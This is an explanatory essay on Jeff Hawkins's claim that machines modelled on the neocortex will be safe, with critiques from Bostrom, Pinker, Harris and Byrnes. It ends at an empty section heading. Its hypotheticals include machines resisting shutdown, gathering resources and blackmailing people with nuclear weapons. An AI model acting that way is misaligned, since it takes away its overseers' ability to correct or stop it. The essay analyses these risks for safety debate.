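# Jeff Hawkins's argument that intelligent machines are safe because goals come from the old brain

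## Hawkins's theory of the neocortex and the terms of the dispute

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), the American engineer and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins argues that intelligent machines will not threaten humanity's existence by their own choice. In his view, the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, is the organ of intelligence and learns a model of the world. Hunger, fear, the urge for status and other motivations come from the rest of the brain, which he calls the old brain. He concludes that a machine that copied only the neocortex would have knowledge but no wants of its own. Some of his critics accept that intelligence and motivation can be separated but deny that safety follows. They and Hawkins disagree about whether a machine with a rich model of the world and no inborn drives would be safe once people had built it and given it work to do.

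Hawkins came to neuroscience from the computer industry. He founded Palm in 1992 and co-founded Handspring in 1998. He designed the PalmPilot organiser and the Treo, one of the first smartphones. In 2002 he set up the Redwood Neuroscience Institute to study the neocortex, and in 2005 he co-founded Numenta, which works on brain theory and on AI derived from it. Numenta's Thousand Brains Project aims to build machines based on his theory. The Gates Foundation gave $2.7 million towards the work, according to Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*. In January 2025 Numenta turned the project into an independent nonprofit, with Hawkins as research adviser and board member.

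### One circuit, many copies

The human neocortex is about the size of a large dinner napkin and two and a half millimetres thick, and it makes up roughly 70 percent of the brain's volume. Different regions handle vision, touch, hearing and language. In the 1970s the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that these regions look very alike under the microscope, and he proposed that they all carry out the same basic procedure. On this account, a region does vision because its input comes from the eyes. Mountcastle called the unit that repeats across the neocortex a cortical column, and he thought the human neocortex had grown so large, so fast, because evolution had made more copies of it.

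Hawkins described one piece of supporting evidence to the podcast host Guy Kawasaki. Experimenters rerouted the nerve pathways of developing ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached cortex that normally handles hearing, and the animals came to see with it. In blind people, visual areas often take on touch or hearing. These findings show that cortical tissue is flexible, but they don't show that it runs a single algorithm. Hawkins allows for some local variation. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, he mentions extra machinery in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans that dogs and rats lack.

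He usually puts the number of columns at about 150,000, which assumes that each takes up around a square millimetre of the sheet. This figure is approximate, and the argument about safety does not depend on it. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) treats the column as a convenient unit with no physical boundary. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) gives it a diameter of 300 to 600 micrometres, which would mean several times as many columns.

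### A fingertip on a coffee cup

Mountcastle left open what a column does. Hawkins's answer is the Thousand Brains Theory, and his favourite example for explaining it is a coffee cup.

Suppose someone reaches into a dark cupboard and touches a cup with one fingertip. The column that serves this patch of skin may receive only the feel of a smooth curved edge, which could also come from a bowl or a jar. But the column also receives information about how the finger is moving, and according to the theory, it uses this to compute where the fingertip is on the object. As the finger slides down from the rim, the column pairs each new sensation with its location. Together, the pairs form a model of the whole cup, with a flat side below the rim and a handle partway around, although the fingertip never feels more than a small part at once.

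A location is defined relative to a reference frame, which is a system of coordinates like the x, y and z of school geometry. Hawkins holds that each column attaches a reference frame to the object itself, so a cup's handle keeps the same place in the model however the cup is turned.

Hawkins takes the mechanism from the hippocampal complex, a set of regions that mammals use to map their surroundings (and which, on his own division, would fall within the old brain). It contains grid cells, each of which fires whenever the animal stands at any one of many points that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. As the animal walks, even in the dark, different cells become active. Because the pattern of any one group of grid cells repeats, it takes several groups with different spacings to fix the animal's position. If a single group distinguishes 20 positions before repeating, ten groups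 together distinguish 20<sup>10</sup>, or about ten trillion. Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2019 that every column of the neocortex has cells of this kind, and that they track a fingertip over a cup much as the hippocampal cells track a body through a room.

The evidence for this is uneven. Grid cells in the hippocampal complex are well established. For the neocortex, the 2019 paper cites brain-imaging signatures in a few regions and some recordings from individual cells in humans and rats. These suggest that grid-like cells exist there but are far from showing that every column has them. Hawkins has since grown more confident, and said on The Jim Rutt Show that researchers have found them everywhere they have looked.

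A column can use the same coordinates to work out movements. Adding a movement to a location gives a new location, so subtracting the starting location from the destination gives the movement between them. A column with a model of the cup can therefore supply the movement that takes the finger from the rim to the handle. The subtraction works for any destination but does not determine which one to use, and this is the starting point for Hawkins's view that a model in itself has no purposes.

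Throughout this process, the model predicts what the fingertip will feel next, including what it will feel at the handle before it gets there. People rarely notice these predictions until one fails. In *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, a talk at MIT, Hawkins (2017) moved a hand along the lectern and remarked that he would have noticed even a slight dip, so his brain must have been expecting a flat surface. If the cup has a new chip in its rim, the prediction for that spot fails, which means that either the model was mistaken or the cup has changed. The person attends to the spot, and the column can correct its model. The column needs no teacher for this because the next sensation provides the right answer.

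A single finger must move around to identify the cup, whereas a whole hand can often do it in one grasp. Hawkins attributes this to what he calls voting. Each fingertip has its own columns. Input from the thumb might fit a cup, a bowl or a jar, while input from the index finger might fit a cup or a jug. Long-range connections link the cells that stand for the same object in different columns, so activity for "cup" in one column strengthens activity for "cup" in the others, and candidates that fit only some of the evidence drop out. Columns that receive input from the eyes can take part too. On this view, thousands of columns hold partly different models of how the cup looks, how it feels and what noise it makes on a table, and the brain has no master copy. The theory takes its name from these thousands of models, although Hawkins puts the total number of columns at about 150,000.

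*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes Monty, an early software version of the theory in which "learning modules" act as columns. A module with one sensor has to move the sensor across an object to recognise it, but several modules can recognise it without movement by voting.

Hawkins believes that abstract knowledge, such as knowledge of science or politics, works in the same way as knowledge of cups. This matters to the dispute because a machine that could only handle cups would not worry anyone. A person might arrange historical events in a reference frame of time or place, and a mathematical operation might count as a movement from one idea to another. He believes this mostly because the brain regions that handle concepts are anatomically similar to those that handle touch. He told The Jim Rutt Show that his team has only parts of an explanation.

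### From prediction to world models

Before Hawkins proposed his theory of reference frames, he put prediction at the centre of his account of the neocortex in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the science writer Sandra Blakeslee. The book, as quoted in Peter Morville's *Mental Models*, calls prediction "the primary function of the neocortex, and the foundation of intelligence". In that account, the neocortex stores sequences of patterns and predicts what comes next by retrieving the ones that resemble its current input.

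This suits a melody, where each note follows the last whatever the listener does, better than it suits a moving finger, where the next sensation depends on where the finger goes. In the 2017 talk Hawkins said this problem led to the newer theory. His team asked how a column could predict the result of a movement, and concluded that the column must represent the finger's location on the object. By the time of *A Thousand Brains*, the learned model had replaced prediction as the central idea. Prediction was still what the model makes possible and the test of whether the model is good.

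In *Palmistry* (2004), a review of *On Intelligence*, the theoretical neuroscientist Peter Dayan was not wholly convinced by the book's attempt to define intelligence as prediction. He pointed out that the world contains far more structure than any animal can use. A carpet, for example, has a lot of visual texture, nearly all of it irrelevant to any task, and a brain that modelled it faithfully would waste capacity or even blur distinctions that matter. Dayan also noted that the book did not discuss how the brain assigns value to outcomes, so that some count as success and others as failure. Neuroscientists widely believe that this involves systems below the cortex. Dayan saw the omission as a gap in a theory of the brain, but seventeen years later it became a large part of Hawkins's reason for thinking machines safe.

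The shift to models also changed what Hawkins means by intelligence. He now judges it by how rich the learned model is and whether the method of learning it is general. In Numenta's *Conversation with Jeff Hawkins*, he objects to measuring intelligence by performance on tasks, since an engineer can always build something that excels at one task. A program whose only coordinates are the squares of a chessboard may play superb chess but would be useless with a coffee cup. A dog is plainly intelligent, though it could never pass for a human in conversation.

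In the forum post *How Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Fit into the TBP?*, he adds that intelligence should depend on how a system works inside, just as a toaster and a laptop both contain computers although they do very different things. His requirements include sensing the world directly, moving the sensors in order to learn, holding knowledge in reference frames, and manipulating the world to achieve goals. A machine that met his definition could therefore pursue a goal, and Clay and colleagues design their learning modules to propose "goal-states", which other modules break into simpler steps or a motor system acts on directly. Hawkins denies only that the neocortex, or a machine modelled on it, has goals before something else supplies them.

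### What Hawkins assigns to the old brain

In humans, that something else is the old brain, Hawkins's term for everything apart from the neocortex, from the spinal cord and brain stem upwards. This is not an accepted anatomical division, and neuroscientists dispute how cleanly the brain splits along this line. Hawkins assigns breathing, heart rate, eating, sex, the emotions and basic behaviours to the old brain. He told Kawasaki that the neocortex responds to emotions but does not generate them.

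He also says the old brain directly controls the muscles. Hawkins and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that, as far as anyone knows, every column has an output related to movement, but those signals go to structures outside the neocortex, such as the spinal cord. When the hand closes on the cup, columns have worked out the path to the handle and older circuits carry out the movement. The older circuits can also override the neocortex, as when a person decides to hold their breath but the body's need for oxygen eventually forces them to breathe. Hawkins sees much of human life as a contest of this sort that the neocortex tends to lose, as in the book's line "We eat the cake", which readers have copied into Goodreads' *A Thousand Brains Quotes*.

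### Drives, goals and other terms

A *drive* is a built-in source of motivation, such as hunger or curiosity, or an engineered equivalent, such as a reward signal that scores a machine's behaviour during training. A *goal* is an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about. Goals can come from drives, as when thirst makes someone want the coffee in a cup. They can also come from learning or from someone else's instructions. A waiter can have the goal of carrying the cup to a table without being thirsty.

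An *instrumental subgoal* is a goal that a system adopts only because it helps to reach another goal. Getting a finger through a cup's handle, for example, is an instrumental subgoal of drinking from the cup. A *final goal* is one that the system pursues for its own sake. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of goals, so a program that only names the object under its sensor is not an agent.

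An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Hawkins tends to use the phrase more narrowly, to mean a threat to humanity's existence.

The *orthogonality thesis* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is one of Hawkins's main targets. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Because the thesis concerns only which combinations are possible, it does not determine which goals a particular machine will have, or whether it will have any.

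## Hawkins's case that intelligent machines will not turn on us

Hawkins's answer to the question that the orthogonality thesis leaves open is that a machine will have the goals people give it and no others. He defends this answer in chapter 11 of *A Thousand Brains*, "The Existential Risks of Machine Intelligence", and has repeated it in interviews since. He does not number the steps of his argument, but in its strongest form it has five premises:

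1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.
2. A model of the world has no goals of its own.
3. A machine built around such a model will therefore have only the goals that its designers put into it.
4. Designers will add safeguards and will keep the machine responsive to later requests.
5. A machine that disobeyed anyway could not seize enough resources to prevent people from stopping it.

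Hawkins concludes from these five premises that intelligent machines will not turn on people of their own accord. The first three are about what intelligence is, and he draws them from his theory of the neocortex. The last two are claims about how engineers and institutions behave, which neuroscience does not support. Someone could accept his entire account of cortical columns and still doubt that companies will design machines carefully.

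### A map that can learn

Hawkins explained the first two premises to the AI researcher Lex Fridman in *Jeff Hawkins* (2021), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He compared the brain's model of the world to an architect's model of a house, which lets the architect look at the house from any side, or work out the distance from the garage to the swimming pool, before the house exists. In the same way, a person can imagine and compare the results of several actions without performing any. The model that Hawkins considers harmless therefore covers the consequences of actions as well as facts, and a good enough model would include what happens when somebody tries to switch the machine off.

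Hawkins compares such a model to a road map to show that it has no purposes. The map contains the route from any town to any other, but "a map will not desire to go someplace", he writes in the book. A traveller can use it to visit a friend, and an army can use it to plan an invasion. He says the same is true of the neocortex, which can work out how to reach a goal but does not supply one.

The comparison separates knowledge from purpose well, but a paper map does not learn. In Hawkins's theory, a column learns by moving its sensor, so something has to choose where the sensor goes next. He told Fridman that the neocortex is like a map that can learn but is otherwise inert, and that people have to embed it in something else before it will do anything.

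Hawkins told Fridman that he could build a machine that modelled the world deeply and did not care whether anyone turned it off or destroyed it. Fridman replied that this wasn't obvious to him. Hawkins answered that the desire to live comes from evolution and has little to do with intelligence, and gave the example of the hummingbird in his backyard, which cares about its offspring too. He added that a machine might even be conscious and still have no desire to live.

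Fridman then brought up the Stoics, who thought that reflecting on death helps people live well, and suggested that a machine might likewise pursue its goals better if it saw itself as something that can come to an end. Hawkins granted that one could call a neocortex useless without some motivation, but insisted that it would never reason from "I understand the world" to "I care to live". This did not quite answer Fridman, who was asking whether a machine that already had a goal might come to value its survival as a means to that goal. Hawkins was denying only that understanding alone produces a wish to survive, which is a weaker claim and much easier to defend.

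### Hunger, tigers and robots on Mars

If the neocortex only works out how to reach a goal, something else must choose the goal. Hawkins illustrates this in the book with an imaginary conversation. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex reports two places nearby that have had food in the past. The route to one follows a river, and the route to the other crosses an open field where some tigers live. The neocortex says this "calmly and without value", but the old brain associates tigers with danger and releases chemicals into the body and brain that amount to the message "Whatever you were just thinking, DON'T do that."

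In this story the old brain sets the goal, which is food, and then judges the plans that the neocortex comes up with. The neocortex, which is the part Hawkins wants to build, knows where the tigers are and how to avoid them. The conversation also suggests the outline of an answer to Dayan's complaint that *On Intelligence* did not discuss how the brain assigns value to outcomes. The old brain has to recognise that a thought in the neocortex is about tigers, and the story does not explain how.

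Hawkins expects useful machines to have goals, although readers can easily take his map analogy to mean the opposite. He told Fridman that, besides its equivalent of a neocortex, a working system needs a physical or virtual body, goals, and some notion of danger and of things it shouldn't do. A virtual body could be very unlike an animal's, and his example is a system that lives on the internet and moves by following links. In the book he imagines sending robotic construction workers to Mars. Someone has to give them a reason to build, because, as he remarks, nobody would want to find them "lying around in the sunlight all day".

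Hawkins claims that goals don't appear by themselves. A smart car could learn the roads, its owner's habits and the behaviour of pedestrians, but its makers would have to tell it what matters in driving. It would not tire of driving one day and decide to do something else. Hawkins thinks the car could understand people this well without becoming like them, just as a person can learn a great deal about apes without becoming one.

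The third premise needs qualifying, because Hawkins also expects his machines to make plans. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2025, he again discussed the robots on Mars and described one that has to repair a broken tool without a screwdriver. It looks around for something with the right features and settles on a nail clipper. The robot adopted finding a nail clipper as an instrumental subgoal without a designer specifying it, and a robot that couldn't do this would be of little use so far from Earth. The premise is therefore plausible only if it refers to final goals, which designers choose, while the machine works out many of the steps. Hawkins's critics concentrate on those steps, since no designer might have approved some of them.

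### Brakes, later requests and the "two improbabilities"

Hawkins expects designers to limit what a machine will do in pursuit of its goals, as they already do with other products. His own car, for example, normally obeys the accelerator and the brake pedal, but it overrides him and brakes if it detects an obstacle he is about to hit. He compares this with the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm, and the second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. Hawkins does not think Asimov's laws will suit every intelligent machine, but he expects engineers to build in safety behaviour of some kind.

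The car example shows that engineers often add safeguards without needing to believe that the machine has hostile aims, and that a safe machine does not always obey. When Fridman raised this, Hawkins agreed that intelligent systems will sometimes ignore commands, but he rules out a machine that does so to serve purposes of its own. The two kinds of refusal might look the same to a driver. Telling them apart requires knowing why the machine refused, which is simple for a braking system that follows a rule an engineer wrote, but may be much harder for a machine that has learned most of what it knows.

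Hawkins then turns to what he calls goal misalignment, the danger that worries many AI researchers most. He fairly describes it as a case where people give a machine a task, the machine pursues it in a way that harms them, and it treats them as an obstacle when they tell it to stop. He notes that this is sometimes called the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, after the tale of an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop.

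He replies that the threat "depends on two improbabilities". One is that the machine accepts the first request but ignores all later ones. He writes that we "have to go out of our way to design in motivations" and asks why anyone would design a machine that behaved like that. The other is that the machine can seize enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. He thinks this would require control of "the vast majority of the world's communications, production, and transportation".

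The danger is real only if both things happen, so Hawkins can defend his case by showing that either is unlikely. If each had a probability of one in a hundred and they were unrelated, the chance of both would be one in ten thousand. But Hawkins gives no figures, and the two may well be related, because a machine determined to finish its first task would have a use for extra resources. It is also unclear whether a machine would need most of the world's transport just to escape the few people who operate it.

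Hawkins considers blackmail as a possible shortcut, in which a machine in charge of nuclear weapons threatens to use them if anyone tries to stop it. He answers that people pose the same threat and that societies have already taken precautions. No single person or organisation controls the whole internet, and launching a nuclear missile takes more than one person. These precautions would also hold back a machine if people did not give it more access than they would give one another.

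In a research meeting at Numenta, Hawkins used himself as an example to argue that a machine would accept later requests. He was discussing *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Hawkins found this hard to believe. He said that he might pursue something aggressively himself, but would say OK if someone asked him not to.

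This fits badly with the rest of his argument. Hawkins stops when someone asks him to because he has a human concern for what other people want. On his own account, that concern comes at least partly from the old brain, which he proposes to leave out. A machine without an old brain would have no urge to either defy or comply with a request. Designers would have to build in the willingness to stop, along with the machine's other goals. The fourth premise therefore assumes that they will want to do this and will know how.

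### What Hawkins does fear

Hawkins nevertheless told Fridman that AI is a dangerous technology, perhaps particularly so, and that he was "totally worried about it". People could apply it badly, fail to foresee the results or deliberately use it to do harm. He said he disagrees with other people only about whether AI systems would create an existential risk on their own.

Hawkins has long seen self-replication as a much greater danger. At a conference in 2014, he said that AI was not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate was, according to a summary reproduced in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014). The book also describes anything that can copy itself, especially viruses and bacteria, as a potential existential threat, but adds, in a passage collected by Goodreads, that "Intelligence, on its own, is not."

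Hawkins thinks the danger comes from self-replication rather than intelligence. A virus has no intelligence, yet one infected person can start a pandemic because the virus copies itself without anyone's help. Hawkins told Fridman that many people could soon be able to engineer a virus capable of wiping out humanity, and that this scared him. He thinks people confuse intelligence with self-replication because humans have both and have done a great deal of damage to the planet and to other species.

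Self-replication also matters to Hawkins's argument because, as he pointed out, evolution requires it. If machines copied themselves with small variations and competed for resources, the ones that tended to survive would become more common, and after enough generations the machines might have something like a survival instinct. This is the only way Hawkins's account allows drives to arise without a designer. The website Human Progress carries a related argument that AI systems are like domesticated animals, in that people shape them to be cooperative, and so they should not turn out selfish unless people let them evolve in uncontrolled competition.

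Fridman suggested that companies might find self-replicating machines profitable, since a factory that makes robots is worth more if robots can also make the factory. Hawkins said this was a reason to regulate such machines, not to give up intelligent ones. He did not expect to see a factory that builds new factories in the next hundred years, because it would need to find its own raw materials and energy and run its entire supply chain. If people remained part of the process, he would not call it self-replication, unless the machines had duped them into helping.

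The hundred-year estimate is reassuring about factories but not about software. A program can copy itself in seconds onto computers people have already built, so it needs no mine or power station of its own. Hawkins included the virtual world when he warned Fridman against self-replication, and he advised never creating a self-replicating system. His argument relies on people following that advice.

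Hawkins thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks. Intelligent machines could help people understand and reduce dangers such as climate change. They could also carry human knowledge beyond the Earth. He told Fridman that he did not want humanity to die out, but that if it did, he would feel better knowing that machines had preserved what it had learned. He also considers the old brain itself a danger. *A Thousand Brains* follows its chapter on the risks of machine intelligence with a section on human intelligence that includes a chapter on existential risk.

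### The exchange with Sam Harris

Hawkins met firmer opposition from Sam Harris in *The Future of Intelligence*, a July 2021 episode of Harris's podcast *Making Sense*. Harris, a neuroscientist and author, had long warned about advanced AI. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account of the conversation, Harris argued that people are going to build machines that think many times faster than humans, so fast that even their makers will not understand what is going on inside them. He concluded that with so much complexity, there must be countless ways to stumble into grave danger despite everyone's best efforts.

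Hawkins accepted that there were risks but denied that they were existential. He said that people who worry about existential threats "don't understand what intelligence is" and confuse it with how humans have treated animals and one another. He thought an intelligent machine would be much more like a smart computer. People could put bad things into it, just as they could make bad cars, "but we don't do that". The listener objected that every culture says the same about itself until its norms break down. The objection is fair. Harris was worried about accidents, and carmakers have built bad cars without meaning to.

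Soon afterwards, Hawkins told Fridman that Harris's use of the word "intuition" about the risks of AI had shown him what the problem was. Hawkins said he was not speaking from intuition but describing something he was building and understood well enough to know what it would do. People who lack this understanding, he said, imagine something like a human or an animal, only smarter.

Fridman replied that understanding a mechanism does not always reveal its effects. Twitter's engineers, he said, knew how their early recommendation algorithm worked but could not have foreseen what it would do to society once millions of people were using it. Hawkins answered that a computer's designer can't predict what software people will write for it, and some of them will write viruses. But the designer can be certain that no software will add another register, one of the small storage units built into the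 processor. Hawkins was distinguishing effects that can't be predicted from effects that can't happen unless somebody deliberately causes them.

For the analogy to support his case, Hawkins has to show that a new final goal would be like a new register rather than a new program. A register is part of the hardware, which stays the same whatever the computer runs, so knowing the design is enough to rule out a new one. What a machine learns is more like software, since it changes with experience and its designer does not write it line by line. If a new final goal could arise in that way, knowing the design would do much less to rule it out. Hawkins treats goals as being like registers because, he argues, the neocortex has no component that generates them.

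Hawkins's appeal to engineering knowledge is also limited because he had not yet built the machine. In 2014, in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, he expected to finish working out the neocortex in less than five years. Seven years later he told Fridman that the remaining work was an engineering problem that might, optimistically, take a few years. In 2025 his colleague Viviane Clay explained on The Jim Rutt Show that their software, Monty, could recognise objects but was not yet doing much to manipulate the world. Hawkins may still be right about how a finished machine would behave, but nobody had been able to observe the machines that matter most to his argument, the ones with bodies and goals.

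Hawkins's claim to knowledge is also limited to machines modelled on the neocortex. He does not think that the artificial neural networks behind most current AI work like this, and chapter 8 of his book is called "Why There Is No 'I' in AI". His confidence in his own design therefore does not automatically extend to the systems that other companies have built, even if the map analogy applies to them too.

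Four years after the Harris interview, Hawkins gave much the same argument on The Jim Rutt Show. He said a model of the neocortex would have no desires or goals until someone assigned it some, and that people could use it, like a map, for good or bad ends. Marauders might use a map to find a town and burn it down, but nobody would call the map dangerous. His team was not copying the amygdala, a deep brain structure he associates with aggression and the fight-or-flight response, and did not want to. He saw the risk in how people apply the technology, and considered that a responsibility for his own team and everyone else who uses it. He dismissed the idea that such machines would run out of control and take over the world, and thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was badly wrong on this subject.

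### Zador, LeCun and Pinker

Other scientists have reached similar conclusions without Hawkins's theory of the neocortex. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that intelligence does not produce an urge to dominate. They consider it an adaptation like horns or claws, and horns do not create a wish to fight. People tend to equate intelligence with the urge to dominate because intelligence helped the ancestors of humans survive and win status. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

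Zador and LeCun infer from other intelligent animals that the pursuit of dominance is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, though males sometimes fight over females. These examples support the claim that a mind can be intelligent without enjoying power. They are less relevant to whether a machine might seek power as a means to something else, as a peaceful person might buy up land to build a railway.

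The dangers they take seriously are more immediate ones, such as weapons, lost jobs, growing inequality and failures in systems on which lives depend. They write that even if armies of superintelligent robots fought a third world war, the robots would remain under human command and "we will have only ourselves to blame". Like Hawkins, they deny that machines will decide to attack people but do not promise that people will be safe.

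The psychologist Steven Pinker also separates intelligence from goals, writing in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans evolved by competing, so their brains combine reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. Pinker attributes those goals to a circuit in the limbic brain, a group of structures linked to emotion that Hawkins would include in the old brain. In Pinker's view, it is a mistake to treat that circuit as part of the nature of intelligence.

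Pinker otherwise sees intelligence quite differently from Hawkins, as a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge about how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain, whereas Hawkins believes in a single general algorithm. Pinker, Zador and LeCun also define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which means an intelligent system needs a goal from somewhere before it can show its intelligence. Hawkins's definition allows a machine to be intelligent with no goal. The argument that motivation comes from outside intelligence does not depend on which of them is right about the brain.

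Pinker also supports Hawkins's view that a disobedient machine could do little. Without human cooperation, he writes, it would be an "impotent brain in a vat". It would have to build faster processors, the infrastructure to power them and robotic limbs to act on the world, which it could not do unless people worked to give it control. Pinker also partly answers Harris's worry about speed. He argues that knowledge comes from testing ideas against reality, so a machine that thinks a million times faster must still wait for events in the physical world. He advises against building a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off.

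Pinker is just as dismissive of the fear that a machine might cause a disaster while carrying out its instructions. One of his examples is an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam, which floods a town because it does not care about the people who drown. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but cannot understand what its makers meant.

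The second of these complaints is hard to reconcile with Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something. If the two are different, an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. The AI at the dam could know that its makers would hate to see the town under water, but this would be just another fact in its model of the world unless somebody had given it a goal that included the townspeople.

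## The reply that accepts the separation and rejects the conclusion

Pinker's example of the AI at a dam is also a problem for Hawkins, and some of his critics start from it. They agree that having a good model of the world doesn't give a machine motives, and conclude that safety depends on which motives people add and how well they add them.

The orthogonality thesis is the best-known version of the premise both sides share. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes intelligence to be skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and points out that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire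 to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom draws support from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including what people consider good, and still have no motive to do anything. Hawkins makes much the same point when he says that a map has no desire to go anywhere. Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume, though. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a highly intelligent agent might never come to hold them, or might have a stronger desire that overrides them.

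Bostrom is also as wary as Hawkins of imagining machines in human form. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes old science fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a wholly different ancestry would find her attractive. Bostrom thinks an AI could be much less humanlike than the alien, because the alien evolved and would probably care about food and injury. Hawkins's complaint on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people who worry about AI picture a cleverer human or animal therefore doesn't apply to Bostrom, though it may apply to many others.

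The two men therefore start from almost the same premise and draw opposite conclusions. Hawkins reasons that because intelligence supplies no goals, a machine will be safe unless somebody gives it hostile ones. Bostrom reasons that intelligence supplies no benevolent goals either, so nobody can "blithely assume" that a superintelligent machine will care about human welfare. Both inferences are sound within limits, but neither settles how real machines will behave, because those machines will have goals that can't be inferred from the premise.

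Neither the orthogonality thesis nor the map analogy therefore shows whether intelligent machines would be safe. Bostrom's warning also relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals would give a machine reason to gather resources and remove threats to itself. He also thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only calculating the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. He points out in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that installing a chosen goal would be easy, even for people who already know how to build the intelligence.

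Bostrom gives three ways to predict what such a machine will want. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a particular goal, it may have inherited human motives because they copied a human brain, or its situation may make certain subgoals useful whatever its final goal. Hawkins would leave out the old brain, so he can't appeal to inheritance. He depends on the designers' success, and Bostrom offers that kind of prediction only if they "can successfully engineer the goal system".

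### Drives, tasks and tax returns

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "goal". When Hawkins denies that a model of the world has goals, he mostly means drives. Building on Mars is an assigned task, and finding the nail clipper is an instrumental subgoal. A statement that is true of drives may be false of subgoals, so an argument that uses "goal" for both can seem stronger than it is.

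Bostrom ran into the same difficulty with an ally, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who had written that advanced AI systems would show "basic drives" unless somebody counteracted them. Bostrom found the term unhelpful because it suggests a psychological tug. He remarked that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although most have a good reason to, since not doing so causes trouble that interferes with their other aims.

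The tax return example helps to explain why Hawkins and Bostrom often talk past each other about survival. When Hawkins says a machine will have no desire to live, he means that no built-in urge will push it to protect itself. Bostrom can accept that. He expects many machines to protect themselves without any urge or fear of death, for the same reason people file their taxes, which is that doing so serves their other goals.

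An assigned task also differs from a drive in that it depends on learned concepts. Getting out of debt is an explicit goal, but nobody is born with the concept of debt. A person has to learn what money is before wanting to owe less of it, and the wanting must come from something other than that learning. Similarly, if a machine learns its concepts from experience, its designers can write a reward signal before training starts, but they cannot refer to the machine's concept of a Mars colony, because it does not have one yet. Hawkins says that the makers of a smart car will have to tell it what matters in driving, but it is far from clear how they would do this for a car that learns as a brain does.

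### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has worked on that problem and answered Hawkins directly. He is an unusually sympathetic critic who credits Hawkins's writings with helping to push him towards his own view of the brain. Like Hawkins, he expects that people could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the flexible abilities of a human being, by copying how the cortex learns. He set out his view of the brain in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, part of a series that he first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026.

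Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part has to learn its job. His "learning subsystem" takes up more than 90 percent of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. His "steering subsystem", which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that evolution has written into the genome. Hawkins would put the hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum in the old brain, but both men separate a general learner from a source of motivation.

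The steering subsystem might have one rule that produces goosebumps in the cold and another that responds to undernourishment by causing hunger and rewarding the cortex for getting food. Byrnes argues that such rewards are the main reason a human cortex learns to do useful things for a human and a squirrel's cortex learns to do useful things for a squirrel, even though both run roughly similar algorithms. Similarly, programmers already train the same algorithm to play either chess or Go by changing its data and reward.

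The difficulty is that the steering subsystem has no direct access to what the cortex has learned. Byrnes gives the example of mice, which run away from an expanding dark shape overhead because it is often a bird. A mouse's visual cortex might well learn to recognise the shape, but which neurons come to represent it depends on the animal's experience, so the genome cannot contain instructions for wiring those neurons to the escape circuit. Mice rely instead on a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem, whose bird detector is connected to the escape circuit from the start. A fixed detector can pick out dark blobs or the taste of sugar, but not popularity or soy sauce.

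In Byrnes's summary, Hawkins argues that a copy of the cortex alone would be harmless, then mentions that finished machines will also have a source of goals. Byrnes finds each point reasonable but sees "a gaping hole" when the two are taken together. "A cortex by itself was never the plan", he writes. If engineers intend to attach a steering subsystem to the cortex, they need to know whether the combination is safe.

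Byrnes admits that his summary may be a bit mean. Hawkins acknowledges the need for goals and safeguards, and he told Fridman that it was "a very interesting problem, how to build those in". But in saying so he concedes much of Byrnes's argument. If building them in is still a problem, Hawkins's knowledge of the neocortex cannot by itself justify his confidence about how the whole machine will behave.

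### The Judge and the Mars colony

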